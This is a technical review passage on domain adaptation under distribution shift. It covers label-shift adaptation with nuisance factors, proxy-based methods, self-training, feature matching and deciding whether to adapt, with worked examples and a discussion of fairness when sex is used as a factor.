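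Sun and colleagues again varied the relation between $y$ and $z$ over 21 target domains, each with 512 images and no patients from the training set. The curves had the same three shapes as on Colored MNIST. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the images themselves gave a similar ranking of the methods, though all scored lower.

This is evidence that the frequency estimate works on real X-rays, but not that the assumption behind it holds between real hospitals. Sun and colleagues made the target domains by changing how often each combination of sex and disease occurred within one dataset, which leaves $p(x \mid y, z)$ unchanged. Another hospital might have different scanners or sicker patients, which could change it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a fixed $p(x \mid y, z)$ is the method's central weakness. Recording more factors in $z$ makes the assumption more plausible but adds more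 frequencies to estimate.

Leaving out calibration on CheXpert lowered the AUC of all the methods and made it vary more between runs, although their ranking stayed the same. It also opened a large gap between TTLSA and the oracle. Since the oracle used the same uncalibrated classifier, the extra loss must come from estimating the frequencies. The same happens in the running example. If the classifier treats shape as right 90% of the time instead of 75%, EM converges to 0.25 for the green images instead of 0.10. TTLSA then follows shape whenever shape and color disagree and loses the whole gain in accuracy, as Algorithm 1 did with an overconfident stable predictor.

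### Average accuracy and the worst-off group

Sun and colleagues also used four standard benchmarks in which the test data have their own mix of combinations:

- CelebA: hair color in photographs of celebrities, with sex as $z$.
- Waterbirds: the type of bird, with the background as $z$.
- MultiNLI: whether one sentence implies another, with the presence of negation words as $z$.
- CivilComments: whether an online comment is toxic, with mention of a minority group as $z$.

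The table compares the average accuracy of ERM and TTLSA. It also gives worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the worst-off combination of label and nuisance factor, before and after adaptation. The classifier before adaptation is the balanced one from logit adjustment. Sun and colleagues chose the settings separately for average and worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Share of the largest combination, training → test | Average, ERM | Average, TTLSA | Worst combination, before adaptation | Worst combination, after adaptation |
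|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 79.3% | 74.9% |

TTLSA beat ERM on average only on Waterbirds, where the mix of combinations changed the most. On CelebA and MultiNLI the mix hardly changed, so there was little to adapt to. On CivilComments the largest combination became even more common, which favored ERM because ERM had learned mainly from that combination.

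Before adaptation, the balanced classifier was competitive with group DRO, a method designed to protect the worst-off combination of label and nuisance factor. Its worst-group accuracy was within half a point of group DRO's on three datasets and 2.6 points lower on CelebA. Adaptation then lowered worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, including a 33-point drop on CelebA. The method aims for the highest average accuracy, so it favors common combinations, possibly at the expense of rare ones.

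### The fairness objection

When $z$ is sex or race, TTLSA uses a patient's demographic group to help predict whether the patient is ill. Two patients with the same signs of disease can get different predictions because their groups differ. Glocker and colleagues argued in 2022 that information about sex and age in the same kind of pre-trained X-ray features could bias predictions of disease.

Suppose that in the target hospital 90% of one sex and 10% of the other have a disease, and that a sign in the X-ray correctly indicates whether a patient has it 75% of the time. The adapted classifier then always diagnoses according to sex, as it did with color in the digit example. Its average accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for the invariant predictor. But it diagnoses the disease in every healthy patient of the first sex and misses it in every ill patient of the second, while the invariant predictor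 errs on 25% of patients in every group. With less extreme disease rates of 60% and 40%, adaptation would change the probabilities but no diagnoses, assuming the classifier diagnoses disease when its probability is above one half.

Sun and colleagues reply that people often demand equal treatment because they want models to work well for populations with a different makeup, and that adaptation can achieve this. They suggest that using the information can benefit all groups. The CheXpert curves don't test whether all groups benefit, because they show AUC for all patients together. The worst-group results on three of the benchmarks are evidence against it.

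They concede that their reply does not cover cases where using $z$ is wrong or forbidden regardless of its effect on accuracy. In an appendix, they ask developers to check empirically that a particular use of $z$ is socially beneficial. They also warn that others could cite adaptation methods to play down the dangers of misusing sensitive information, and that hospitals may record $y$ or $z$ with different errors, which adaptation could absorb, biasing the results.

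A developer who accepts the objection can still use the balanced classifier from step 1. Switching to SFB would not avoid the problem, because its unstable representation may encode sex even if nobody specified it as a factor. TTLSA at least makes the dependence explicit, since the developer has to choose $z$ and can inspect the estimated frequencies.

### How the premises differ from those of SFB

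| | TTLSA | SFB |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same in every domain | $p(x \mid y, z)$ | $P(Y \mid X_S)$ |
| Labels for the nuisance factor in training | Required | Not required |
| Training domains | One can be enough | Several that differ |
| Changes in how common each label is | Part of the method | Harmful if $X_S$ is an effect of the label |
| Dependence between stable and unstable features given the label | Allowed if it is the same everywhere | Violates complementarity |
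| An unstable feature that is absent from training | Not covered | Covered by the theorem |
| What the developer must calibrate | The classifier for $(y, z)$ | The stable predictor |

The earlier hospital example, where the disease was rarer in the target, shows the advantage of estimating label frequencies. Algorithm 1 without the base-rate repair was right for 73.5% of target patients. If the training records include the blood marker as $z$, TTLSA correctly estimates that 69% of patients with a positive marker have the disease, and it reaches the best possible accuracy of 91.5%.

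But TTLSA assumes that the disease causes the symptom. If $X_S$ is instead a risk factor for the disease, TTLSA does the same harm as the base-rate repair did in that case, so knowing $z$ does not remove the need to know the causal direction.

TTLSA can handle some kinds of dependence that SFB can't. Suppose green ink makes digits harder to read in every domain, so shape predicts the label correctly for 65% of green digits and 85% of red ones. A classifier trained on labeled pairs learns both rates. If 10% of the green target digits are "5–9", predictions from shape are "5–9" for 38% of them, and TTLSA recovers the correct 10%. A method that used the average rate of 75% for both colors would estimate 26%.

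TTLSA still makes errors when a dependence appears only in the target. For example, if color depended on the label in training but copies shape in the target, as in world B, TTLSA makes the same mistake as Algorithm 1.

ACTIR makes the same assumption about $p(x \mid y, z)$ as TTLSA but doesn't observe $z$. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce TTLSA's need for $z$ labels by training a model on the labeled examples to predict the missing ones. When only about 6% of the training examples had $z$ labels, average accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds and CelebA and fell by less than a point on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%. The paper's summary that accuracy "barely drops" is therefore too generous, especially since the validation data kept all their $z$ labels.

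### When nobody has recorded the nuisance factor

A nuisance factor may be missing from the training data altogether. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022), the domains consist of the same subgroups $u$ in different proportions, and nobody observes which subgroup a case belongs to. The target prediction has nearly the same form as TTLSA's:

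$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto \sum_u p_s(y \mid x, u)\, p_s(u \mid x)\, \frac{p_t(u)}{p_s(u)}.$$

To recover the subgroups, the method needs two extra variables in the training data, a proxy and a concept. A proxy is a noisy sign of the subgroup, such as a patient's region when the subgroups differ by income. A concept is a summary of the features that carries their whole influence on the label within each subgroup, such as a doctor's notes on the spread of an infection. In the target domain, the method needs only the ordinary features. The proxy and the features must each have at least as many possible values as there are subgroups, and their distributions must differ enough between subgroups for the equations to have a unique solution. The method doesn't identify which subgroup is which, but it doesn't need to, because the formula sums over all of them.

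In a simulation with 10,000 cases, one subgroup made up 10% of the training domain and 90% of the target domain. The unadapted classifier had an AUC of 0.686 in the target domain, and standard corrections for label shift did no better. The proposed method reached 0.813 with a noisy proxy, closing a little over half of the gap to a classifier trained on target labels, which had 0.919. Knowing the subgroups in training would have raised the method's AUC to 0.917, so nearly all of the remaining gap came from having to infer them.

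*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating the subgroups. It learns a "bridge function" that turns the distribution of the proxy into a prediction of the label. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look the same, 68% have the proxy and 74% have the disease in one training hospital, while both figures are 50% in another. If there are two subgroups, the disease rate is a linear function of the proxy rate, so a target hospital where 32% of these patients have the proxy must have a disease rate of 26% among them. The calculation doesn't use the size of the subgroups or the accuracy of the proxy.

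The method needs proxies in the target domain, and either concepts in that domain or several training domains. There must be at least as many training domains as subgroups. If the hidden factor varies continuously, no finite number of domains guarantees the right answer, although Tsai and colleagues report that adaptation could still work with two.

In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) need only one extra source of information in training, either a proxy or unlabeled data from several other domains. They infer the hidden factor, train a separate output layer for each of its values, and use Lipton and colleagues' label-shift method to estimate how common each value is in the target. Their guarantee requires that each value of the hidden factor clearly dominates for some inputs.

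They write that TTLSA and SFB do not address shifts in a hidden confounder, but this is only partly right for TTLSA. They assume that $p(x, y \mid z)$ stays fixed, which implies that $p(x \mid y, z)$ does too. TTLSA would therefore cover their setting if the training data included labels for the confounder.

The method had the highest accuracy on all five prediction tasks from US census surveys. It beat the best alternative by 9.6 points on commuting time, 2.9 on public health insurance and 2.7 on income, but by less than one point on employment and on whether people had moved house. The two largest gains were on the tasks with an artificial proxy. The shifts were also extreme. In the three tasks that used proxies, the minority group grew from 5% to 95% of the data.

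Proxies may also fail to distinguish some values of the hidden factor, as when an inspector gives the same rating to two factories of different quality. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, group the hidden values that the proxy can't distinguish. They prove that the target prediction can still be uniquely determined if the training domains mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also requires that the differences in the hidden factor that matter for the outcome appear as differences between groups, which a developer can't test directly.

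Rahiminasab and colleagues' algorithm chooses the cases for which an expert should supply a proxy, and also uses a few target labels. At the largest shift they tested, its mean squared error was 0.067 on data from a clinical trial and 0.132 on census data. The older method of Tsai and colleagues had errors of 0.110 and 0.150. At the smallest shift, the older method was slightly better on two of the five datasets. In all five, Rahiminasab and colleagues generated the hidden factor, the proxy and the outcome artificially. The target labels may also explain part of their algorithm's advantage.

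*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) generalizes the EM estimate of class frequencies to labels that need not come from a finite list of classes. This might eventually help with nuisance factors such as age, which Sun and colleagues had to split at the median. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) uses proxies to estimate the effect of an intervention in a new domain, rather than to predict the label there.

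## Self-training and feature matching, with and without a stable predictor

SFB and TTLSA each rely on a relation that they assume is the same in the target domain as in training. Many popular adaptation methods don't use such a relation. They either retrain the classifier on its own target predictions or match the target features to the training features. Neither approach can detect whether color's relation to the label has reversed.

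### Learning from the model's own predictions

Ordinary pseudo-labeling, also called self-training, retrains the model on its own predictions, often over many rounds. Many versions keep only the confident predictions. Others take the pseudo-labels from a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of those of the model being trained, the "student". The teacher changes more slowly than the student, but it isn't a separate source of information, because averaging models that rely on color usually produces a model that also relies on color.

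Entropy minimization works without explicit labels. The entropy of a prediction with probability $p$ is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$ and zero at $p=0$ or $p=1$. Lowering it pushes each prediction toward the label the model already favors. Tent (Wang et al., 2021) minimizes entropy as the target images arrive. It changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers, which keep internal features within a standard range. It can therefore strengthen or weaken existing features but has few parameters for learning new ones.

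T3A, a 2021 method by Iwasawa and Matsuo, adjusts prototypes instead of training the network. It keeps a list of feature vectors for each class, starting with the final layer's weights for that class. Each target image's features join the list for the predicted class, and T3A keeps only the entries with the lowest entropy. The average of each list is that class's prototype, and a new image gets the label of the prototype that best matches its features.

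*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats entropy and pseudo-labels as feedback signals for "test-time learning" and lists feedback from tools, environments or users separately. A stable predictor is closer to this outside feedback, because its relation to the label comes from the training domains and does not change as the model adapts.

### How a model reinforces a reversed feature

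Suppose green indicated "5–9" in the training domains, and color predicted the label correctly 85% of the time on average. In the target domain, however, 90% of green images are "0–4". A model trained on both features assigns odds of 3 to 1 to shape and about 5.7 to 1 to color. It therefore predicts "5–9" for every green image and "0–4" for every red one, and classifies 10% of target images correctly.

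| Shape and the old meaning of color | Share of target images | Model's confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the same label | 30% | 94% | 25% |
| Point to different labels | 70% | 65% | 3.6% |

Every pseudo-label matches the old meaning of color, so training on them raises the weight on color. Shape matches the pseudo-labels on only 30% of the images, so its weight falls and eventually turns negative. The model then treats a "5–9" shape as evidence for "0–4". Confidence approaches 100% and entropy approaches zero, while accuracy stays at 10%.

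Keeping only the confident predictions doesn't solve this. It selects the images where shape and color indicate the same label, but three quarters of those pseudo-labels are wrong. T3A has the same problem, because its list for "5–9" contains only green images, most of which are now "0–4".

The outcome is different if the model starts with more weight on shape than on color. The pseudo-labels then match shape, so they are right 75% of the time. Color matches the pseudo-labels on only 30% of the images, so its weight becomes negative, which is the correct direction in the target domain. But shape predicts the pseudo-labels perfectly, so its weight keeps growing, color never outweighs it, and accuracy stays at 75%. Algorithm 1 reaches 90% on the same images because it fits color separately and corrects for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

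Ordinary pseudo-labeling worked on Colored MNIST even with reversed colors, possibly because it started from an IRM model that already relied mainly on shape.

If color is unrelated to the label in the target, it matches shape's pseudo-labels half the time. Color's weight then shrinks to zero, provided shape started with the larger weight.

### When self-training removes an unstable feature

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more general version of this last result. The classifier computes a score $w_1^\top x_1 + w_2^\top x_2$, where $x_1$ is the signal and $x_2$ is the unstable feature. In the source (training) domain, $x_2$ correlates with the label. In the target domain, it is Gaussian noise, independent of the label and $x_1$. The algorithm receives no information about which features are which.

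The algorithm starts from the source classifier and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the average of $e^{-|\text{score}|}$ on unlabeled target data. This loss is a convenient substitute for entropy. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weight vector to length 1, because otherwise it could lower the loss just by making the weights larger. Chen and colleagues show that pseudo-labeling gives the same result if it relabels the data after every step.

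Self-training lowers the unstable feature's weight without an explicit penalty, because the feature adds noise to the scores and noise usually raises the loss. If the signal gives an image a score of 2 and the unstable feature adds or subtracts 1, the average loss is 0.209, compared with 0.135 without the noise. Near the decision boundary, noise has the opposite effect. If the signal gives a score of 0, the same noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.368. Self-training therefore removes the feature only if enough images have a clear signal.

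The theorem has two groups of conditions to ensure this:

- The signal must form a mixture of clusters that lie far enough from the decision boundary. Each cluster must have a single peak and be neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The source classifier must place substantial weight on the signal, have a low loss on the target data, and rely only slightly on the unstable feature.

Under these conditions, the weight on the unstable feature falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With finite data, this holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of unlabeled examples is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\delta)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 16 times as many examples. The theorem doesn't bound the final accuracy. A separate result shows convergence to the best classifier when the signal is a single feature with a Gaussian distribution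 in each class and the initial error is small enough.

A low initial loss is not enough to prevent the weight on the unstable feature from growing. Chen and colleagues describe a case where most images are extremely far from the decision boundary and a few are very close to it. The distant images already have almost no loss, so the few near the boundary determine the direction of training, and they increase the weight on the unstable feature.

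The experiments used neural networks on images with artificial correlations. In the CelebA experiment, hair color predicted gender perfectly in the source data but not in the target data. In the digit experiments, color correlated with the label only in the source data.

| Task | Target accuracy before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
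| Digits, ten classes, source correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Digits, ten classes, source correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

In the last two rows, a small increase in the source correlation turned a nine-point gain into a five-point loss. Without target labels, a developer could not tell which case applied.

On the two-class digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. For more than 90% of the images, the average score over different colors moved away from zero without changing sign, and the score varied less between colors, as the theory predicts.

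These results do not contradict the example of the reversed feature, because the theorem assumes that the unstable feature is unrelated to the label in the target. Under that assumption, the best possible classifier ignores the feature.

### Matching feature distributions

Feature matching takes another approach. It looks for a representation of the input that predicts the source labels and has the same distribution in the source and target. A classifier that works on the source representation should then also work on the target, or so the argument goes. With $\phi$ for the representation and $g$ for the classifier, domain invariant projection (DIP), a standard form of the method, solves

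$$\min_{g,\phi} R^{(1)}(g\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^{(1)}_{\phi(X)} = P^{(T)}_{\phi(X)},$$

where 1 marks the source domain and $T$ the target. In practice, developers replace the constraint with a penalty on some measure of the distance between the two distributions. One common choice trains a second network to distinguish source features from target features, and trains the representation to make this difficult.

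The constraint does not use labels. In the digit example, half of the images are green in both the source and the target, so color satisfies the constraint perfectly, as does shape. DIP then chooses the representation with the lower source error, which is color. Its accuracy is 90% in the source domain and 10% in the target.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call color a label-flipping feature, meaning that its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the source and the target. Their remedy uses conditionally invariant components (CICs). These are features whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain:

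$$P^{(m)}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big) = P^{(T)}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)\quad\text{for every source domain } m \text{ and label } y.$$

A CIC is also a stable feature if the label frequencies stay the same, but generally not if they change, as with the symptom in the hospital where the disease was rarer.

To find CICs, Wu and colleagues use an existing method called the conditional invariant penalty (CIP). CIP trains a classifier on several labeled domains and penalizes differences between domains in the feature distribution within each class. The resulting classifier, $h_{\text{inv}}$, is the stable predictor.

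When label frequencies change, they first estimate the new frequencies from the predictions of $h_{\text{inv}}$, as in the base-rate repair, and then reweight the training data. In a simulation where 10% of target labels were positive, this raised CIP's accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4%. But always predicting the common label would score 90%. The reweighted classifier scored only 50.3% on the balanced source domains, so it was probably predicting the common label almost every time.

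### Detecting a reversal without target labels

A stable predictor can reveal that another classifier has failed. Let $h$ be a classifier trained by any method, with error $R^{(1)}$ in the source and $R^{(T)}$ in the target. Let $D^{(1)}$ and $D^{(T)}$ be the shares of cases where $h$ and $h_{\text{inv}}$ disagree, and let $r$ be the source error of $h_{\text{inv}}$. Theorem 12 in the paper by Wu and colleagues implies that, if the label frequencies have not changed,

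$$R^{(T)} \ \ge\ R^{(1)} + D^{(T)} - D^{(1)} - 2r.$$

The developer can estimate everything on the right from source data and unlabeled target data. A sharp rise in disagreement is a sign that $h$ is making many more mistakes.

A simpler argument gives a bound that is never weaker than the theorem's. Whenever the two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and $h_{\text{inv}}$ is wrong at the same rate $r$ in both domains. Therefore $R^{(T)} \ge D^{(T)} - r$. The same reasoning in the source domain gives $R^{(1)} \le D^{(1)} + r$, so the theorem's bound can't exceed this one. The table applies both bounds to a classifier that follows the old meaning of color.

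| Accuracy of shape | Disagreement in source | Disagreement in target | Lowest possible target error, Theorem 12 | Lowest possible target error, simpler bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 70% | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| 95% | 14% | 86% | 72% | 81% | 90% |

With a weak stable predictor, Theorem 12 is useless here, and even the simpler bound is not enough to prove that the color classifier is worse than guessing. Neither bound requires complementarity, which is an advantage over Algorithm 1, but they give only a range for the error.

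The experiments fit this pattern. In a simulation where the stable classifier was about 80% accurate, the limit from Theorem 12 was far above DIP's actual accuracy. On rotated MNIST digits, where the stable classifier was more than 90% accurate, the limit was close to DIP's actual accuracy and showed that DIP could learn the flipped feature when the matching penalty was very large.

If the stable predictor is weak overall, the developer can apply the test only to images where it is confident. In the simulation, this made the limits much more precise, and for some penalty settings they were enough to establish that DIP was right on fewer than half of those images. Wu and colleagues suggest showing experts clear images on which the two classifiers disagree, which takes much less work than labeling the whole target set.

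However, their Corollary 13 allows the developer to choose any region of the input space, which is too broad. On images where shape agrees with the old meaning of color, the shape classifier is wrong 3.6% of the time in the source but 75% of the time in the target, while the corollary would permit a difference of only about seven points. The region should therefore depend only on the stable features. The stable classifier's confidence, which the experiments used, satisfies this condition.

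### Matching jointly with a stable feature

The same idea can prevent the failure in the first place. JointDIP, the new algorithm in the paper, first obtains a conditionally invariant representation $\phi_{\text{inv}}$, usually with CIP. It then minimizes the source error as DIP does, but matches the new representation together with the invariant one:

$$P^{(1)}_{(\phi,\phi_{\text{inv}})(X)} = P^{(T)}_{(\phi,\phi_{\text{inv}})(X)}.$$

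Color alone passed the matching test, but color and shape together fail it. They point to the same label on 70% of source images but, if we keep the old meaning of color, on only 30% of target images. JointDIP therefore rejects color, while Algorithm 1 uses the same change in agreement to work out color's new meaning.

Theorem 15 assumes that the label produces the features, that all classes are equally common in every domain, and that the random variation around each class average has the same distribution everywhere. It also assumes linear representations and exact matching, so it applies only with unlimited data. Under these assumptions, if $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ is linear and has a different average for each class, every representation that JointDIP can choose is conditionally invariant between the source and the target. JointDIP's target error is then no higher than that of the best classifier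 built on $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ alone, as long as JointDIP's representation has at least as many dimensions as $\phi_{\text{inv}}$. For a nonlinear $\phi_{\text{inv}}$, the paper proves only the invariance, and it needs a stricter condition on the distribution of $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ in each class.

The assumption about random variation excludes world B, where color copies shape in the target. If color depended on the label in the source, shape and color would agree on 70% of the images in both domains. JointDIP would therefore use color, and its accuracy would fall from 90% in the source to 60% in the target.

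Wu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 18 features and on rotated MNIST digits with a white bar as the flipped feature. In some domains the bar appeared on 90% of the images of one class, and in the rest it appeared on 90% of the images of the other class. The table gives average target accuracy over ten datasets.

| Method | Simulated data | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one source domain | 58.9% | 87.8% |
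| DIP with one source domain | 34.5% | 91.0% |
| DIP with all source domains | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| CIP | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| JointDIP with one source domain | 85.4% | 93.5% |
| Training on labeled target data | 97.9% | 100.0% |

On the simulated data, JointDIP avoided DIP's failure and also beat CIP. CIP had to discard features that changed across the source domains, but JointDIP could use those that were similar in the last source domain and the target. The setup favored JointDIP, since Wu and colleagues deliberately chose a source domain that resembled the target except for the flipped features. Matching all the source domains also prevented most of the damage, because the flipped features already changed direction among those domains.

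On the simulated data, JointDIP leaves useful features unused. The six invariant features it relies on can give an accuracy of 82%, by a calculation from the published formulas. The six flipped features have much less noise, and using them in their new direction would give more than 99.9%. The two sets are independent given the label, and the classes are balanced, so the premises of Theorem 4.4 hold. With enough unlabeled data, Algorithm 1 could in principle recover almost all of the missing accuracy, but Wu and colleagues did not compare their methods with SFB.

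### Collapse in online adaptation

Methods such as Tent often update the model after every batch of target images. Small errors can then accumulate until the model assigns almost every image to a few classes. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured how often this happens on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes.

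EATA updates the model only on predictions that are confident and sufficiently different from earlier ones. The mix of classes changed during the test. At a learning rate chosen for stability, EATA's average error was 50.8% and none of three runs collapsed. At 60 times that rate, the error rose to 77.0% and four of eight runs collapsed. Tent collapsed in all three runs at 320 times its best learning rate and in all three at 600 times.

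These are stress tests more than estimates of how often deployed systems fail. Amar and Lindenbaum also disabled the part of EATA that keeps the model close to its original weights. In an ordinary benchmark, Tent reduced error from 55.8% to 51.0%. But a slower rate doesn't guarantee safety over long periods. When the same 50 classes dominated in all five passes over the data, EATA's error at 30 times the stable rate rose from 58.1% in the first pass to 78.6% in the fifth.

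The proposed remedy, SCALAR, stores recent predictions and rescales them so that each class receives a chosen share, by default an equal one. The model then trains partly on the rescaled predictions. With SCALAR, none of the eight fast EATA runs collapsed, and the average error was 57.0%. But equal shares can be the wrong target. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes were present and adaptation was slow, SCALAR with equal shares had an error of 48.7% in the fifth pass, compared with 44.2% for EATA alone.

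SCALAR's warning sign is a fall in the effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. This would not detect a reversed feature. The color-following model predicts "5–9" for half of the images and "0–4" for the other half, so its effective number of classes is 2, the maximum, even though its accuracy is 10%, and rescaling would change nothing. The experiments covered image corruption and changes in class frequencies, so their success doesn't show that stable online adaptation is safe when a correlation reverses.

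### Large pretrained models as teachers

A developer might hope to use a large pretrained model as the stable predictor instead of training one. CLIP and SigLIP, for example, learned from huge collections of captioned images. They can classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by comparing it with a written description of each class. These models have not learned the correlations specific to the developer's training domains, such as which color went with which digit.

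In *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, Yan and Wang (2026) adapt vision–language models to unlabeled images using the models' own zero-shot predictions. They rank images by the gap between the two highest class scores, select the same number for each class where possible, and gradually include more. Training changes only the class prototypes and the image network's normalization layers, much as in T3A and Tent. They report consistent improvements over the zero-shot models, but not over every competing method on every dataset.

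The pretrained model is an outside teacher only at the start of this procedure. Afterward, the teacher is a moving average of the model in training, so it can pick up any unstable features the student learns. Freezing the original model would avoid this, but the frozen model would still have to satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 4.4. Yan and Wang warn that the original model's confident predictions may be wrong when the images change.

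Pretrained models can also rely on correlations from their own training data. Suppose such a model identifies cows and camels correctly 95% of the time on their usual backgrounds, grass and sand, and 70% of the time when the backgrounds are swapped. Its accuracy is 92.5% in a domain where 90% of the animals have their usual background, 82.5% where half do, and 72.5% where only 10% do. The same prediction has a different chance of being right in each domain, so the model is not a stable predictor.

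If the developer wants to reuse the background as the unstable feature, complementarity fails as well. When cows and camels are equally common and half of each have their usual background, grass carries no information about the label. But the teacher labels 62.5% of the animals on grass as cows. Even if the developer somehow knows that the teacher's accuracy is 82.5%, the bias correction gives an estimate of 69% for the share of animals on grass that are cows. For an animal on grass that the teacher labels as a cow, the combined prediction gives a probability of 91%, but the true probability is 76%.

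A developer can partly test a frozen teacher on the labeled training domains. If predictions with the same confidence are right more often in one domain than in another, the teacher isn't stable. If its mistakes on images with the same label depend on the background, the developer shouldn't use it to reinterpret the background. Passing both tests is weaker evidence than failing one, because the target domain may differ in a way that none of the training domains do.

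## Deciding whether to adapt in a new domain

A developer with a trustworthy stable predictor can always leave it unchanged in a new domain. Adapting is better only if there is enough target data, if one relation between the unstable features and the label holds throughout those data, and if the premises of Theorem 4.4 are close to true. A developer can use unlabeled data to check the first condition and part of the second. A handful of labels is usually more useful than thousands of unlabeled cases for checking the third.

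### How much unlabeled data is enough

In the digit example, the bias correction starts from the average of $f_S$ over the green images. Each value is either $a$ or $1-a$, where $a$ is the accuracy of shape, so the standard deviation is at most half the gap between them, $(2a-1)/2$. With $n$ green images, the average has a standard error of at most $(2a-1)/(2\sqrt n)$. The correction then divides by $(2a-1)^2$, which gives

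$$\text{standard error of the corrected } P(Y=1 \mid \text{green}) \ \le\ \frac{1}{2(2a-1)\sqrt{n}}.$$

This ignores the sampling error in $e_0$ and $e_1$. The table shows how many green images are enough to keep the standard error below 0.05, regardless of how accurate color really is.

| Accuracy of shape | Soft pseudo-labels | Randomly drawn pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 123 | 152 | 100 |
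| 75% | 400 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 60% | 2,500 | 62,500 | 100 |
| 55% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

When the stable predictor is 75% accurate, one labeled image is as informative as four unlabeled ones. This matches the relative efficiency that *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives for adaptation compared with using true labels, $e_0+e_1-1$, which is 0.25 here. The paper doesn't derive this figure, which seems to describe the case where color is uninformative. Labels have the largest advantage when color is most useful. If color is right 90% of the time, for example, a standard error of 0.05 takes 36 labeled green images or 336 unlabeled ones, an efficiency of only about 0.11.

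A developer deciding whether to follow color only needs to know whether the corrected value is clearly above 0.75. If color is right 90% of the time, about 150 green images put the estimate two standard errors above that threshold, compared with about 1,460 if color is right 80% of the time. Detecting a small gain takes much more data than detecting a large one, so a developer with a few hundred images can reasonably ignore small gains.

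These figures assume that the premises hold. More images do not help in a case like world B.

### Batches that mix domains

Target data often come from several cameras, hospitals or periods at once, but Algorithm 1 learns a single relation for the whole batch. Suppose 90% of green images have the label "5–9" in one domain and only 10% do in another, while shape is equally reliable in both.

| Share of the batch from the larger domain | Corrected probability for green | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the smaller domain |
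|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 82% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.86 | 86% | 10% |

In an even mixture, the two relations cancel and the algorithm ignores color. This does no harm, though adapting to each domain separately would give 90% accuracy. An uneven mixture is more dangerous because overall accuracy rises while accuracy in the smaller domain collapses. The developer would not see this in the average over all target cases, even with a label for every case.

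Pooling domains can break complementarity if shape is also less reliable in one of them. For example, pooling sharp scans from one hospital with blurred scans from another would recreate the earlier case of shared errors, where adaptation lowered accuracy from 75% to 70%.

Developers can avoid mixing domains by running the algorithm separately for each camera or hospital. Each group then needs its own few hundred cases, so a developer with a weak stable predictor may have to either mix domains or not adapt.

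### Relations that drift during use

The same problem arises over time. Suppose the developer keeps refitting the color classifier to the latest 400 green images, and the meaning of color suddenly reverses. For the next 75 green images, the refitting data are still mostly old cases, so the algorithm uses the old meaning and is right 10% of the time. For the following 250, old and new cases roughly cancel, and the algorithm relies on shape. It learns the new meaning only after that. Its average accuracy over the first 400 green images after the reversal is 66%, compared with 75% for the stable predictor.

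Ignoring sampling error, adaptation therefore helps on average only if reversals are at least 650 green images apart, or about 1.6 windows. A shorter window recovers faster but gives noisier estimates. If the stable predictor is right 55% of the time, a standard error of 0.05 requires a window of 10,000 green images, which is useful only when change is very slow.

Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, propose a way to choose the window without labels. They study several imperfect labelers, such as simple rules or classifiers from related tasks, whose accuracy changes over time. Their algorithm compares how often the labelers agree in windows of different lengths. It can use a long window when the rates are similar, and it uses a shorter one when older data give different rates. Earlier methods required the developer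 to state in advance how fast accuracy could change.

With $m$ labelers and a window of $r$ cases, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated agreement is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(m(m-1)/\delta)}{r}} + 12 \times (\text{total change in accuracy within the window}).$$

As the window grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Mazzetto and colleagues report that the method adapted to drift better than fixed windows did on synthetic data, images and videos. But the guarantee is too loose for planning sample sizes. With three labelers, 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is about 0.10. Converting agreement into accuracy can then multiply the error by 40 if the least accurate labeler is right 75% of the time.

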